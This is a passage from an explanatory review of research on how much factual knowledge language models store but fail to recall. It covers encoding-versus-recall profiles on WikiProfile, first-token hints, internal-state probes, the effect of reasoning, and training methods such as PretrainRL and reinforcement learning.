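A model counts as having encoded a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers ran the recall questions both with and without reasoning before the answer, but ran the encoding questions only without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

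### One fact and five profiles

Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The passage would break off just before "the Boardwalk". A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The results put the fact into one of five profiles for each model:

| Profile | Completes the passage | Answers all four questions without reasoning | Answers all four with reasoning |
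|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with reasoning | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

A model might complete the passage and say where Oasis first played, but name the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk. This is a recall failure unless the model corrects its answer by reasoning, perhaps by listing Manchester bands of the time until it reaches Oasis. Another model might never have stored the venue but infer that a new Manchester band probably started at a well-known Manchester club. This would be inference without encoding, which is not much better than an educated guess.

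### What larger models gain

The table gives the share of facts in the four main profiles. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model recalled without reasoning:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Direct recall among encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
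| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but fewer than 20% of the facts that the models hadn't encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to help a model recall facts it has already encoded.

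Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%. The researchers conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. However, the last column of the table suggests that recall did improve, since the largest Gemma directly recalled almost half of its encoded facts and the smallest only 6%. Recall failures seem to have become more common because the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall.

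Recall failed more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited, a much larger difference.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse and 82.9% when asked directly. This disadvantage disappeared for nearly all models in the multiple-choice versions, so they had probably stored some link in both directions. However, a model can also pick the right option by ruling out the others.

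### How much of the gap comes from the method

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four, which widens the gap between encoded and known facts. GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts when asked only direct questions, and 35% when it also had to answer reversed questions. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, will therefore see fewer recall failures than the main figures suggest.

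The passages may also help a model guess. Each supplies about 100 words of context, although none contains the answer and the researchers rejected completions that were easy to guess. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members and stops before the name of the bassist. A model that has stored many other facts about Glasgow musicians might infer the name without having stored that sentence.

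The smallest Gemma model could complete only about 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal the answers to every model that can read them. But a large model can combine the same hints with much more background knowledge, which may make its encoding score somewhat too high. Passages about events after a model's training data ended could test this, because the model could complete them only by guessing.

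The facts all come from Wikipedia, which other websites constantly copy and restate. The share of missing facts would probably be higher for hospital guidelines or local customs. The repetition of Wikipedia's facts may also explain why rewording the questions did not significantly change the models' overall scores, unlike with the synthetic biographies that models could recite but not use.

### Supplying the first token of an answer

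In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave the model the question and just the first token of the correct answer, instead of a whole passage, then let it continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on questions with answers at least two tokens long.

With that one token, each model corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it did not fall as models got larger. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the improvement depended on having the right token.

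But the right token is also a hint. A model that knows only that the 1900 Olympics took place in some large city can guess "Paris" from the letter P. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and tested the model on each question twice, once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of the partner question's answer. Before being given either token, the model rated the two about equally likely, and neither was among its leading candidates. If the token were only a hint, the model should complete "P" as "Paris" and "L" as "London" with equal confidence.

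Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Suppose that a model always prefers the correct start when it holds the fact and otherwise has no preference. If it holds a share $f$ of the facts, then

$$f + \frac{1 - f}{2} = 0.60 \text{ to } 0.67, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx 0.20 \text{ to } 0.34$$

On that simple assumption, the models held a fifth to a third of these facts in some form. The rest of the benefit on such questions could come from the hint. This was the hardest group of questions. The true share is probably higher for errors where the right start to the answer was already among the model's candidates.

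### Knowledge in a model's internal states

A model may compute more about a question than its output shows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If a model never produced the correct answer, they added it to the sample.

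They then scored the candidate answers in several ways, and measured knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was right. The other score came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state.

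One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Six of the candidate answers, two correct and four wrong, form $2 \times 4 = 8$ pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the model's own true-or-false judgment did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer the probe ranked first.

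On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies considerably between models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

Unlike the output scores, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples. The researchers kept the tested facts out of those examples, so the probe can't have learned the answers there, but it may have become better at spotting plausible ones. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them. Knowledge of this kind is of little use to someone asking a question unless a method can first get the model to produce the answer.

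### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helps a model solve problems with several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help the model remember a date. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, which keeps the stored knowledge the same. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and test, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more with questions that needed several steps than with simple ones.

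Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real reasoning. A single repetition helped less, and the benefit declined when the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning also mattered, especially when the model had many attempts. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and got the answer. The researchers extracted the related facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length.

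Recalling false facts had the opposite effect. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

### Closed-book scores of the strongest models

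By early 2026, the strongest models had almost exhausted the older closed-book tests. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* provides scores on WikiProfile:

| Model | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | – | 90.8% |
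| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | – | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | WikiProfile | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | WikiProfile | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | WikiProfile | 72.4% | 87.7% |

The WikiProfile scores with reasoning are slightly too high, because they count every fact that a model knew either with or without reasoning. The Natural Questions score is probably too low, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained one of the reference answers word for word.

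Newer models don't always recall more. GPT-4.1 recalled 66.1% of the WikiProfile facts without reasoning, more than the newer GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's scores also improved without further training when Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, rising to 91.5% on TriviaQA and 58.1% on Natural Questions.

### Does PretrainRL add facts or access?

Developers can also train a model to recall facts better. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that models often give a popular wrong answer because it crowds out a rarer right one. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a Qwen3 model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about $10^{-33}$.

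Their method continues training a base model on questions, each with the right answer $o_w$ and a wrong answer $o_l$ that the model tends to give to questions of that kind. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(o_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(o_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(o_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right) + \lambda L_{\text{next-token}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term rewards the model for favouring the right answer over the wrong one. The model can satisfy it just by making the wrong answer less likely, so the researchers added the ordinary next-token loss on the right answer. They tested Qwen3 4B on PopQA and on a set of questions drawn from Wikidata:

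| Training | PopQA: top answer correct | PopQA: correct answer in top 50 | Wikidata: top answer correct | Wikidata: correct answer in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| Preference term only | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Next-token term only | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

The PopQA test questions were also the training questions, so the model had seen the answers, and added knowledge is the simplest explanation for most of the gain there. The 14-billion-parameter model's results support this. Its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 63.4%, but before training the right answer was among its top 50 for only 41.6% of questions. For at least 21.8% of questions, the right answer therefore moved from outside the top 50 to first place. The model may already have stored some of these facts despite ranking the answers so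 low, as in the probe experiment, but this test can't show that because the model had just trained on the answers.

The preference term alone lowered accuracy on PopQA, which is hard to explain if the model missed right answers only because it preferred popular wrong ones. On the Wikidata questions it raised accuracy, while fewer right answers remained in the top 50. This looks more like better access, since the training moved answers to the top that the model already listed. But many of those questions ask for a colour, shape or material, and 50 guesses will often include the right colour by luck.

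Testing facts that the training never mentioned gives a clearer answer. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set and told the models to answer without reasoning. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to its original level. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA.

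The model can't have learned these facts during training, so the gain must come from better access, better guessing or a better sense of what the test counts as correct. Format is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the grader accepted other wordings and the gain carried over to other sets of questions. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that the trained models gave on the first try. The training made no real difference on SimpleQA, where the models were initially right only about 4% or 5% of the time.

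Ma and Hewitt's results show how much answer format can matter in such experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions. Training raised its score from 36.5% to 63.6% when answers had to match the reference exactly, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% when another model first extracted the answer from the response.

### Plateaus in response quality

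Whether a plateau reflects missing facts depends a good deal on the model's size. Of the WikiProfile facts that Gemma 3 4B did not know even with reasoning, 66% were encoding failures, meaning the model had not stored them, compared with 42% for Gemma 3 27B and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. A small model that has stopped improving may well lack many of the facts it needs. A very large one is more likely to have trouble recalling facts it has stored, at least on subjects that Wikipedia covers.

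Missing facts may have limited the Chinese LLaMA models, which were small, but weak Chinese may have limited them too. Researchers could separate these causes by giving each model unfinished passages to complete in both languages. If the models with more Chinese pretraining completed more of the passages but received the same ratings, a limit on stored knowledge would not explain their shared score.

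A model that stops improving under one kind of training may also improve under another. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, ordinary supervised tuning left Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions at 29.5%, slightly below where it started, while reinforcement learning on the same training questions added 16 points without teaching it any of the tested facts. Someone who had tried only supervised tuning could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the missing answers were not in the model.

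Recall failures are harder to see in open-ended answers than in closed-book tests. A model that can't recall that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk can still write a good paragraph about the band that leaves out the venue. A judge without a list of facts to look for may rate that paragraph as highly as one that names the venue.
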